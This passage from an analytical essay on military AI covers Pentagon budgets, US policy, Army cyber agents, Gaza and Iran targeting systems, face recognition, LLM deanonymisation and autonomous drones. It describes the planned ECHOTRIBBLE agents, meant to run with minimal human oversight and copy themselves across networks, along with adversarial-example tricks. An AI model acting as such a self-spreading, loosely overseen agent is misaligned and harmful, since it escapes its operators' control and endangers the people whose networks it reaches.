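On paper the group's budget would grow about 240-fold, but much of that growth is relabelling. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the reconciliation share, $53.6 billion, covers all unmanned efforts, including upkeep and training. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks it down: $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" and $4.3 billion for institutions and personnel. In 2026 the Pentagon requested a combined $16.5 billion for autonomy and counter-drone work. The categories do not match exactly, but the real increase is closer to threefold.

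Congress is unlikely to grant most of the request. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that Senate appropriators doubted another reconciliation bill would pass. In November they proposed giving the group an additional $3 billion from the regular budget instead (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). If the original $1 billion also survives, the group would get about 7% of what it asked for, which is still about 18 times its 2026 budget. The committee's bill is not yet law.

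In October, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, sought roughly $50 billion of reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems. He predicted hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones "this year" and millions in later years. Oliverio reports the $50 billion separately from the $53.6 billion in the 2027 request, but it is unclear from the budget documents whether the two overlap, so adding them could count some of the money twice.

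In December 2025 the Army announced a smaller programme to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. That is about 29 times the $100 per drone in Aguirre's calculation of the cost of a drone massacre. At the Army's price, his 200,000 drones would cost nearly $600 million excluding delivery, which a state could easily afford but few terrorist groups could.

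Even money that Congress has granted can take years to turn into equipment. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the 2025 reconciliation law gave the Defense Department $156.2 billion, but officials had obligated only half of it almost a year after the law passed.

In June 2026 the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, found none of it set aside for the AI software that the president had just ordered agencies to adopt. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail. Commands mostly buy such software from the accounts that pay for training and maintenance, which the war with Iran had drained. Lackey writes on behalf of Onebrief, which sells AI planning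 software to military commands, and he acknowledges its commercial interest. Anyone can check that the emergency request has no line for the software, but his conclusion that adoption may stall is more open to doubt. The regular 2027 request includes more than $1.5 billion for wider access to Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is also used in targeting, according to DefenseScoop's *DoD Wants More Than $2B in Fiscal 2027*.

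### Company spending and what is known of China

Private spending on computing is much larger. Early in 2026, Amazon told investors it planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Together, the three companies planned to spend at least $490 billion. Most of it pays for data centres and chips, although Amazon's figure includes warehouses.

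The closest military equivalent is the "AI Arsenal", a plan for government-owned supercomputers in secure data centres. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* puts the 2027 request at $29.5 billion. If Congress granted the full amount and the Pentagon spent it within a year, it would equal about 6% of the three companies' planned spending. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* describes a $4.2 billion item that may be part of the same plan and depends entirely on a reconciliation bill.

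In the growth formula, more chips raise *k*, the constant that sets the pace of improvement. If *k* rises no faster than the supply of chips, 6% more chips would speed up general progress by at most 6%. That assumes the military uses the chips to develop new models, but much of the demand will be for running existing ones. Classified budgets may include more spending, but hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of data centres would be hard to hide.

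No comparable figures exist for China, whose official defence budget, about 1.78 trillion yuan ($246 billion) in 2025, has no separate line for AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from 2020 purchasing records that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old and leaves out secret purchases. American budgets also mix AI with ordinary drones, so nobody can say with confidence from public records which country spends more on military AI.

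### Washington's orders and a new command

The main American policy is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI under four headings. "Adoption" means getting the most advanced frontier models to staff without delay. "Adaptation" means starting from commercial or open-source technology and building in-house only where security or the mission requires it. "Assurance" covers testing and control, and "accountability" covers civil liberties and commanders' responsibility. Agencies had 120 days to rewrite their buying procedures and 90 days to draw up a plan for more computing power, including a test range for AI.

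The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift from putting caution first to putting speed first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The new memorandum requires systems to be controllable, but defines this as being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A weapon could meet that definition without anyone approving its individual attacks.

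On 30 September Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts and have some of the powers of a separate service such as the Navy. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November that sets the target dates (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Officials are to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial operational capability, meaning it can do a basic version of its job, by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

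The Pentagon has missed ambitious drone targets before. In 2023 it announced Replicator, a plan to field vast numbers of cheap drones to counter China. By 2025 the programme was "limping along" without steady funding or a permanent home, according to Defense One (2026). Late that year the Pentagon folded it into DAWG. A permanent command would give the work a lasting home, but only Congress can provide steady funding.

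### Army Cyber Command's agents

The military was automating cyber operations before language models became useful. The Center for Public Integrity traces one system, IKE, to a 2012 DARPA project called Plan X. Before IKE, operators planned attacks on whiteboards and passed handwritten notes to a central desk. IKE, in use from 2018, tracked the keystrokes of 200 operators and ran strings of programs automatically. It also estimated each mission's chance of success and risk of collateral damage. Commanders could have let IKE continue on its own when the odds of success were high, but they had not yet done so when the Center investigated. IKE cost about $27 million a year.

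IKE's estimates mattered as much as its speed. Ed Cardon, who led the Army's cyber forces from 2013 to 2016, had often failed to get approval for attacks because he could not say how likely they were to work. He thought IKE would give him "a pretty good level of confidence". Automation can therefore lead to more attacks by making officials more willing to approve them, even if the estimates are wrong.

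Army Cyber Command now uses AI agents. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes Task Force Lexington, which the command set up in April 2026 with nearly a dozen people. The task force has designed an entire cyber protection team of agents, with separate ones for jobs such as network analysis. The agents work first in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a network, and later in the Army's real network. People check their work and retrain them before the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that no agent had yet strayed and that his staff loosen the restrictions step by step as the agents learn. For a second effort, Project Griffin, the Army chose two winners from more than 100 proposals for agents that defend networks.

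The Army documents that Biddle (2026) obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* describe the ECHOTRIBBLE programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Its planned agents would move through a network by themselves and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, had not seen those documents but found public records that confirm much of the plan. One page specifies that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. Slides from a June meeting with companies give an example in which the software lands on a laptop, finds nearby devices and copies itself onto them in versions suited to each.

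ECHOTRIBBLE is still a plan. The organisers received 65 proposals and chose one on 8 October, with the contract still to follow. Their slides had scheduled a prototype for about 23 November, some six months after the start of work. Six months from the choice of a bid would be April 2027. If the finished agents copy themselves as the slides describe, they would spread to other machines without extra people, as NotPetya did. The documents do not show that such an agent works against a defended network, or rule out the danger that it might exceed its orders.

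### From commercial model to fielded system

Before the military can use a commercial frontier model in an operation, a government office must buy a licence, which may cover access to the company's servers or a copy of the model for the government's own machines. Secret work usually requires a copy inside a secure data centre with no ordinary internet connection. The plans for the AI Arsenal include such data centres as well as chips, because many existing ones cannot legally hold classified material.

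Engineers can then adapt the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on military documents and so changing its weights. They can also use retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a search program that finds relevant documents and puts them into the model's input along with the user's question. Retrieval makes secrets easier to protect because the search program can skip files the user isn't cleared to read, whereas a fine-tuned model may output secrets from its training documents to any user.

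Engineers then have to connect the model to maps, sensor feeds, message systems and other tools, and decide which actions it may take without approval. This integration is often harder than getting the model. MINT Lab's literature review *AI in War and by the Military* reports an argument by Dubber and Lazar (Lazar founded the lab) that AI can already support each stage of a cyberattack, and that building military cyber agents now depends more on integration than on new inventions. If they are right, a pause in training new frontier models would not stop a military from building such agents with the models it already has.

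Before the military fields a system, testers try it on realistic tasks, attack it to find weaknesses and check that it stops when told to. Users then receive accounts and training, and the supplier moves on to a newer model. NSPM-11 orders agencies to bring in the newest models faster, because the White House thought the public could use better AI than many soldiers and intelligence analysts could.

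### Whether fielded systems keep learning

Most fielded systems do not learn by themselves, and their weights stay fixed until someone installs a new version, as in the Tesla example. American policy favours this arrangement. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required new testing if machine learning changed how a weapon operated, but NSPM-11 ordered that directive revised within 90 days.

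An AI system's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. An agent may keep notes on earlier tasks, and a retrieval system will answer differently when someone adds documents. Army Cyber Command also retrains its agents between tasks, so each agent's experience shapes the next version. This is self-improvement in the broad sense, but people decide what the agents should learn and when to give them more freedom. IKE adjusted continually as it took in new information, and the Center for Public Integrity found no clear way to test such a system, because the version used in combat would differ slightly from the version that passed the test.

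Testing therefore limits how fast a weapon can improve. If a full test takes two months and engineers retrain the software every month, they must either discard every other version or send some into battle untested. An army fighting for survival will often use the untested versions.

The war in Ukraine shows how battlefield data can be used to train military AI. OCHI, a Ukrainian system, gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. Once people or software have labelled the vehicles and soldiers in such video, engineers can use it to retrain the drones' software, and the next flights supply more video.

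This data has serious gaps. An attack drone's camera is destroyed on impact, so confirming whether the strike succeeded often requires video from a second aircraft. Footage of Ukrainian fields may be of little help in a foreign city. But drone software is less likely than driving software to run out of new failures to learn from, because Russian troops change their camouflage, vehicles and jamming in response to the drones. Much of the resulting improvement only keeps up with the enemy, so after years of learning, a drone may be no more likely to hit its target than it was at the start.

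### Customer or driver

There are good reasons to think the military is mainly a slow customer of commercial AI. It plans to spend far less on computing than the companies do, and about 52% of the 2027 request would buy munitions, planes, tanks and ships, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Lackey cites a finding that the newer defence technology companies get less than 1% of Pentagon contract dollars. Replicator's failure and the slow use of the 2025 money are consistent with the bottlenecks Steckler lists. The Senate Appropriations Committee also criticises "the lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative technology. If the military is only a slow customer, cutting its budget would hardly slow AI down.

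However, most of this evidence concerns hardware or the Pentagon as a whole. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 and by October had agents working in its real network. ECHOTRIBBLE went from its first meeting with companies to a winning bid in less than four months. Software needs no factory, so the bottlenecks that delay drone fleets will delay hacking agents much less.

Military demand can also start work that companies would not. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose driverless vehicle could finish a 150-mile course, and the best vehicle covered 7.3 miles. A year later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Google then hired the leader of the winning Stanford team to start its self-driving car project, and private investors paid for most of the later development. In 2016 another DARPA contest, with a $2 million prize, produced Mayhem, a machine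 that found and exploited software flaws without human direction. These prizes were tiny compared with today's budgets, but DARPA offered them when few others were paying for such work. Military money has much less influence on frontier models now that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

Military money has more influence on products that have no civilian market. No ordinary business needs a drone that recognises a camouflaged tank or software that disables an enemy's air-gapped network. Armed forces also hold combat video and intelligence that companies cannot collect for themselves. Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, puts the Pentagon's spending on new technologies in the tens of billions of dollars, more than enough to build specialised weapons on top of commercial models.

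Secrecy lets a programme grow without public objection and keeps outsiders from checking what it has achieved. But it also slows the work, because researchers need clearances, they cannot publish, and one laboratory may unknowingly repeat another's mistakes.

Without any military money, then, frontier models would improve at nearly the same pace, so the customer view is right about general ability. But far fewer of those models would end up in drones or attack software, which makes the driver view right about weapons and is enough to support the second premise. Because the models would improve anyway, a military can also buy each new one as it comes out and gain from self-improvement it did not pay for.

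### The dispute over the race story

Aside from military spending, rivalry could affect the pace of AI development by convincing companies and governments that slowing down is too risky. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the premise of that belief. According to MINT Lab's summary, he argues that the story of a US–China race to human-level AI is largely a Western creation, and that it may become self-fulfilling if it is used to excuse cuts to safety work and speed up military adoption. He points out that Chinese leaders talk more about modernising the economy, and that in formal statements they favour rules to prevent an arms race in military AI.

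Conitzer's second game shows how false talk of a race could start one. At *r* = 3/2, a government holds back if it is at least 67% confident that its rival will too. Suppose each government starts 75% confident, so both hold back. If constant talk of a race lowers that figure to 60%, both will start programmes, and each can then cite the other's as proof that the race was real all along.

Most of the writers in MINT Lab's review take the competition as given and ask how to manage or win it. Some want a government-backed superintelligence project because they think private laboratories are too exposed to spies. Their best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that planners have to judge a rival by its abilities, because statements in favour of restraint are easy to make and outsiders cannot inspect Chinese military laboratories to check them. Wrongly denying that there is a race could lose a war, which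 is worse than wasting money by wrongly believing in one. But this comparison leaves out the chance that wrongly believing in a race starts a dangerous one.

Conitzer's model suggests another reply, that a player that sees little danger will start without needing a race story. AI companies also compete for customers and investors, and would still do so if China did not exist. The story probably matters most to governments that see serious danger and are looking for a reason to wait.

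There is good evidence for the part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that concerns the United States. The White House justifies faster adoption partly by asserting that competitors use autonomous systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but the public text gives no evidence for this. The Pentagon presented Replicator as an answer to China, and the Center for Public Integrity found that American commanders persistently feared falling behind China and Russia in cyber weapons. The argument also requires Beijing to speed up in response to what Americans say and do. That is plausible, but MINT Lab's review still lists it as an open question whether Chinese strategists see a race at all.

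## Finding and killing chosen individuals anywhere

The third premise is that AI lets its owners target individuals anywhere or disable a city's grid. To kill a chosen individual, an attacker has to complete six steps: choose a victim, identify that person among everyone else, locate them, track them until a weapon arrives, get the weapon there and strike. The chance of success against each target, *p* in the formula for expected harm, is the product of the chances at all six steps. If each step works nine times in ten, the attack succeeds about 53% of the time, and a single step that works one time in ten limits the attack to at most a 10% chance of success. AI has so far helped most with choosing and identifying people, which takes only data, and least with getting a weapon to someone far away.

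### Choosing targets in Gaza

The best-documented attempt to automate the choice of targets is Lavender, a program described in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The program used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that it relied on "positive unlabeled learning". In this method, engineers give the program records of some known militants and of a much larger group they know nothing about. The program finds features that are more common among the militants, then scores everyone else by their resemblance to them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists possible features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing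 phones every few months, though many civilians also do both in a war.

Officers set the score above which a person became a target, and at its peak the system marked about 37,000 people. The officers said that the army had checked several hundred names by hand, found that 90% were linked to Hamas, and two weeks into the war let staff adopt the list without looking at the evidence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and ten people could do it in three working days, so reviewing more targets required hardly any extra staff.

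A 10% error rate would mean 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000, but the real number could be higher because the sample tested only one version of the list, and officers lowered the threshold on days with too few targets. The program then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. According to a source who worked with the data team, some civil defence workers had been labelled "Hamas operatives" in the training data.

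The Israeli army rejects this account. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine every target independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the army's software. But the denial that such a tool exists is hard to believe, because Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. The evidence about how carelessly officers used it rests on anonymous testimony.

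### Why most of the people flagged may be innocent

A very accurate classifier can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, if real targets are rare. Suppose that 1,000 real targets live among 10 million people, and that a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly marks 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 990 real targets and about 10,000 other people, so only about 9% of those it flags are the right ones. The same classifier does far better where targets are common:

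| Population | Real targets | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 2.3 million | 30,000 | 29,700 | 2,270 | 93% |

The second row uses Gaza's population and a round number for its fighters. The same program could therefore be right nine times in ten in Gaza and nearly useless for finding a few hundred dissidents in a large country at peace. To be right nine times in ten in the first row, it could mark no more than about one innocent person in 91,000.

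A second test with the same error rates would cut the 9,999 wrong names to ten if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, but they rarely are. For example, if a man has inherited a militant's phone, his call records, location history and contacts will all make him look like a militant for the same reason.

An attacker who cares about errors has to investigate some 11,000 people to find the 990. At one day per investigation, this would take one analyst about 50 years, so the number of targets again depends on the number of staff. An attacker who doesn't care about errors can strike everyone on the list, killing about ten bystanders for every real target. For such an attacker, errors matter only if weapons are scarce. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that the army stopped its mass bombing of junior militants after a week or two mainly to save bombs.

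Persecuting a large group takes much cruder technology, and even bad data is enough because the targets are so common. Suppose the attacker wants to kill a fifth of the 10 million, and has a poor classifier that correctly flags 90% of the group and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 1.8 million members of the group and 800,000 other people, so 69% of the people it flags belong to the group.

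### Identifying a person by face, movements or writing

The Israeli army had records on nearly everybody in Gaza, but an attacker often has only a photograph, a record of a phone's movements or some anonymous posts, and must identify the person from those.

Face recognition software is trained to turn pictures of the same person into similar lists of numbers. To identify a stranger, it searches a gallery of known faces for the closest list. A bigger gallery is more likely to contain the right person but also contains more lookalikes. If a program wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search of the 1.4 billion people in India's national identity system will return about 1,400 wrong matches. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes a small test in which accuracy clearly fell as researchers added between 1,000 and 10,000 strangers to a gallery of 202 people.

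A human check does not reliably catch these mistakes. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 police photographs for the best match to a "suspect" whose own pictures they had excluded. They then put that innocent lookalike in a line-up with five other people and showed it to volunteers who had studied the suspect's face. The larger the gallery, the more often volunteers picked the wrong man and the more confident they were. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which professional examiners were right only about 70% of the time when choosing from the eight closest matches among more than a million passport photographs. Better software can make the examiner's job harder, because the strangers it returns look more like the suspect.

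A record of a person's movements can be enough to identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known result that four points in place and time are enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Someone who has the dataset and knows where a person was at four different times can usually find all of that person's recorded movements.

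Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do the same with writing. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles, removed the identifying details, and gave an agent with web search a summary of what each had written. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. In most of the remaining cases it gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so 10 million accounts would cost $10–40 million, well within a state's means. In a separate test of matching accounts across two databases, using a language model raised the share of accounts that could be linked with 99% of matches correct from 0.1% to 45.1%.

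These users had not been hiding, so they were easier to identify than most people who write under a false name. The agents used only clues that a skilled investigator would also have found, but they made the investigation cheap, which lets *N* grow. Someone who has a target's name would still need to find out where the target is.

### From a name to a place

In Gaza, the Israeli army's software linked people to their family homes. According to +972 Magazine, a program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked the phones of men marked as targets and alerted an officer when one of them entered his house. One of the magazine's sources added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army was using such a tool.

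Tracking a phone is an unreliable way to locate its owner. Human Rights Watch found that neither cell tower data nor a phone's own GPS is accurate enough to guide a precision strike, and that people in war zones often change devices or numbers. One officer told +972 Magazine that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Sometimes a bomb destroyed the house when the target was not there.

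Israel worked far more carefully when the target was important. The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026) reports that Israel had watched nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years before it killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. One camera showed where his bodyguards parked. Algorithms compiled files on the guards' addresses, working hours, routes and usual passengers, automating tracking that had once required laborious visual checks. But Israeli doctrine still required two senior officers to confirm independently that the target was there, and the CIA had a human source who knew about the meeting. Israeli jets then fired as many as 30 precision munitions at the compound. Israel's bombs could not have reached Khamenei if he had been in one of his two bunkers.

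His son and successor, Mojtaba, was harder to track. Ynet's *Hasn't used a phone, computer for over 150 days* (2026) relays a report in the London *Times* that by August he had apparently not touched a phone or laptop since the attack, and was living in an underground bunker. Israeli and American intelligence therefore had to rely on spies, and could not even establish whether he was alive. In late November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) still described him as Iran's leader.

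Automated tracking works better on ordinary people than on the leaders whom states most want to find, because a shopkeeper or a schoolteacher needs a phone, takes the same route to work and has no bunker. It could also work in many places besides Tehran. Security researchers say in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* that the flaws that let Israel into the cameras there exist all over the world and are easy to exploit.

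### Project Maven and the speed of strikes

The American counterpart to these systems is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took over. The resulting Maven Smart System combines video, satellite images, radar and written intelligence on one screen and proposes targets for officers to approve.

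*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven entered use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but a picture of a vehicle does not show who is inside. Shabibi found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm in Somalia, although the number of strikes that relied on it is still secret.

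By the Iran war of 2026, Maven was central to American targeting. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites Pentagon officials as saying that Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Anthropic's Claude model provided a reasoning layer within Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

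On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings. O'Connor cites press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI that copies existing procedures will make the same mistakes faster.

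The supply of targets also limited what speed could achieve. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, although Iran was still fighting. Most of the 13,000 targets were presumably sites and equipment rather than chosen individuals. Maven made the army faster, but every strike still required expensive munitions and a large armed force.

### Drones that complete an attack without their pilots

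Cheap drones might do the last two steps without an army. The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying a kilogram or two of explosive. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025 for roughly $2.5 billion, or between $500 and $600 each.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. A major reason is jamming, which drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone, often in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and hills or buildings weaken the signal.

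Software on the drone can take over at that point. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the program compares each new frame with the last and steers to keep the marked patch in the centre. Kateryna Bondar estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this autonomous guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An attacker then needs one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven. In 2025 Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or about $1,500 per kit. Although a kit costs nearly three times as much as the drone, it lowers the cost of each hit from about $3,700 to $2,700, based on the midpoints of Bondar's ranges.

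Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target. Some drones also carry software that picks out vehicles or soldiers by itself. In their survey, Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the Turkish Kargu-2 can use face recognition to target people without an operator, and they count at least 14 other models whose specifications suggest they can follow or attack individuals. They warn that manufacturers and governments are often vague about what these systems can do and whether anyone has used them without human oversight.

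Recognising a face requires much more detail than telling a soldier from a tree, and it probably doesn't work well from the air. At a distance of 100 metres, a camera 4,000 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 115 metres wide, so a face 16 centimetres across takes up fewer than six pixels. ArcFace, the recognition network in Argueta and colleagues' experiment, normally works on images 112 pixels square, and the drone would have to come within five metres for a face to fill one of those images. A zoom lens would help but would narrow the view, so the drone would need to know where to look, and a hat or a turned head may still prevent recognition.

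Range is a harder limit than recognition. An FPV drone typically reaches 10 to 20 kilometres. Ukrainian and Russian crews avoid jamming by controlling some drones through an optical fibre, but the crew must still be within a few tens of kilometres of the drone. Aircraft that fly much further cost much more. The American XQ-58A Valkyrie has a range of about 4,800 kilometres, and its maker puts the price at $2–5 million. No weapon yet combines the price of an FPV drone, the range of a Valkyrie and the ability to recognise one face in a crowd.

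An attacker can instead smuggle short-range drones close to their targets. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases as far away as Siberia. The operation took about a year and a half to prepare, and President Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot. The operation therefore extended the drones' reach but did not pass the mass-scale test.

Defences are improving too. Troops on both sides hang nets over supply roads, carry shotguns and launch cheap interceptor drones. These methods work on autonomous drones as well as piloted ones. But radio jamming does not stop a drone that needs no radio link, which gives armies a strong reason to buy drones with more autonomy.

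### Deceiving image recognition

A drone that picks its own targets can also be easier to fool than a pilot. The school bus classified as an ostrich and the turtle classified as a rifle were adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a network misjudge them. In the simplest classifiers, the score for "rifle" is a weighted sum of the values in the image. Anyone who knows the weights can shift each value slightly in whichever direction raises the score. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values. If a typical weight is 0.01 and each value moves by 1% of its range, the score changes by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. That may be enough to change the answer, even though no single pixel has changed enough for a person to notice. Deep networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes in much the same way.

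People can't alter the digital image if the camera is on an enemy drone, so they have to alter themselves or their surroundings. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University printed patterned spectacle frames that made a face recognition system mistake one person for another. Designing the pattern required knowing the system's inner workings, and such tricks often become less effective as distance, angle and light change.

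Cruder deception may be more practical. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a camera trained to detect people. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one wore branches from a fir tree. The system had been trained to recognise people walking, so it detected none of them, though a human guard would have noticed the moving box.

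After a failure like that, engineers can retrain the software on images of somersaulting Marines, so the defender has to find another trick. Armies have an advantage here because they capture enemy drones and can study them, while civilians under attack would not know which software the drones were running. Deception can also make an attack worse if somebody makes a bus or a clinic look like a military target to the software.

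### "Slaughterbots" and its critics

The Future of Life Institute's short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), which Russell helped make, shows what mass assassination might look like if every step worked. A salesman presents a drone that fits in his palm, recognises faces and fires three grams of explosive into the victim's skull. He says a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use such drones to kill politicians and, later, students who had shared a political video.

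Real assassinations have been much slower. To kill the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, Israeli agents smuggled a machine gun into Iran in pieces and mounted it in a parked truck. The operator was more than 1,000 miles away, and Maas and colleagues report that AI corrected for a delay of over 1.5 seconds in the link. The AI made the shooter more accurate, but people still spent months preparing the attack. In June 2025 Israel killed more than a dozen scientists and officers within minutes, after years of intelligence work.

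Israel has come closest to doing what the film shows, though without drones or face recognition. It spent $300 million over several years on getting booby-trapped pagers and radios to members of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. In September 2024 it detonated them, killing dozens of people and wounding thousands, including bystanders. The targets carried the devices themselves, so Israel did not have to find or reach them one by one. Even if there were 10,000 devices, each cost $30,000, and the plan depended on deceiving a single customer.

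In *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017), Scharre accepted that somebody could build the drone shown in the film, but disputed four assumptions in the plot. He saw no reason for governments to mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction. He thought defences would appear, from jammers to chicken wire, since three grams of explosive cannot penetrate much. He expected governments to keep such military weapons away from terrorists, and he doubted that terrorists could organise an attack on that scale.

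Russell and three colleagues replied in *Why You Should Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2018), pointing to the vast number of military rifles already in the hands of criminals and insurgents. They also argued that nobody had shown a defence that could protect a whole population. A city can't cover every street, school and bus stop with the nets an army can put over its roads.

Each side has since proved right on some points. Scharre was right about nets, and the film's drone still does not exist. The Black Hornet, a palm-sized helicopter that several armies use for scouting, weighs about 33 grams, flies for some 25 minutes within about two kilometres of its operator, and carries no explosive. At Ukrainian prices, $25 million buys about 45,000 much larger drones. If 30% of them each killed one person, about 14,000 people would die, a horrifying number but not half a city. Russell was right, however,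 that armies would want small anti-personnel drones in huge quantities. Scharre's objection on this point has held up worst, because governments had enough reason in ordinary war to start producing them by the million, without needing a plan for mass murder.

### Whether production is still the limit

Maas and colleagues concluded in 2023 that autonomous weapons were not yet a global catastrophic risk, mainly because production was low and costs were high compared with other weapons of mass killing. They acknowledged that a motivated state could raise production quickly.

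The first reason no longer holds. If 30% of the 4.5 million drones that Ukraine planned to buy in 2025 each killed one person, they would kill 1.35 million people, which is above Maas and colleagues' threshold of a million deaths. The drones would cost $2.5 billion, which is cheap for a large state. The 30% rate comes from attacks on soldiers, vehicles and positions, often under jamming, so the rate against unprotected civilians might be higher at first and then fall as people took shelter. At these prices, a rich government could afford a fleet on a catastrophic scale. Maas and colleagues cite Turchin's suggestion that the price of a drone might first have to drop below a dollar for such fleets to become viable.

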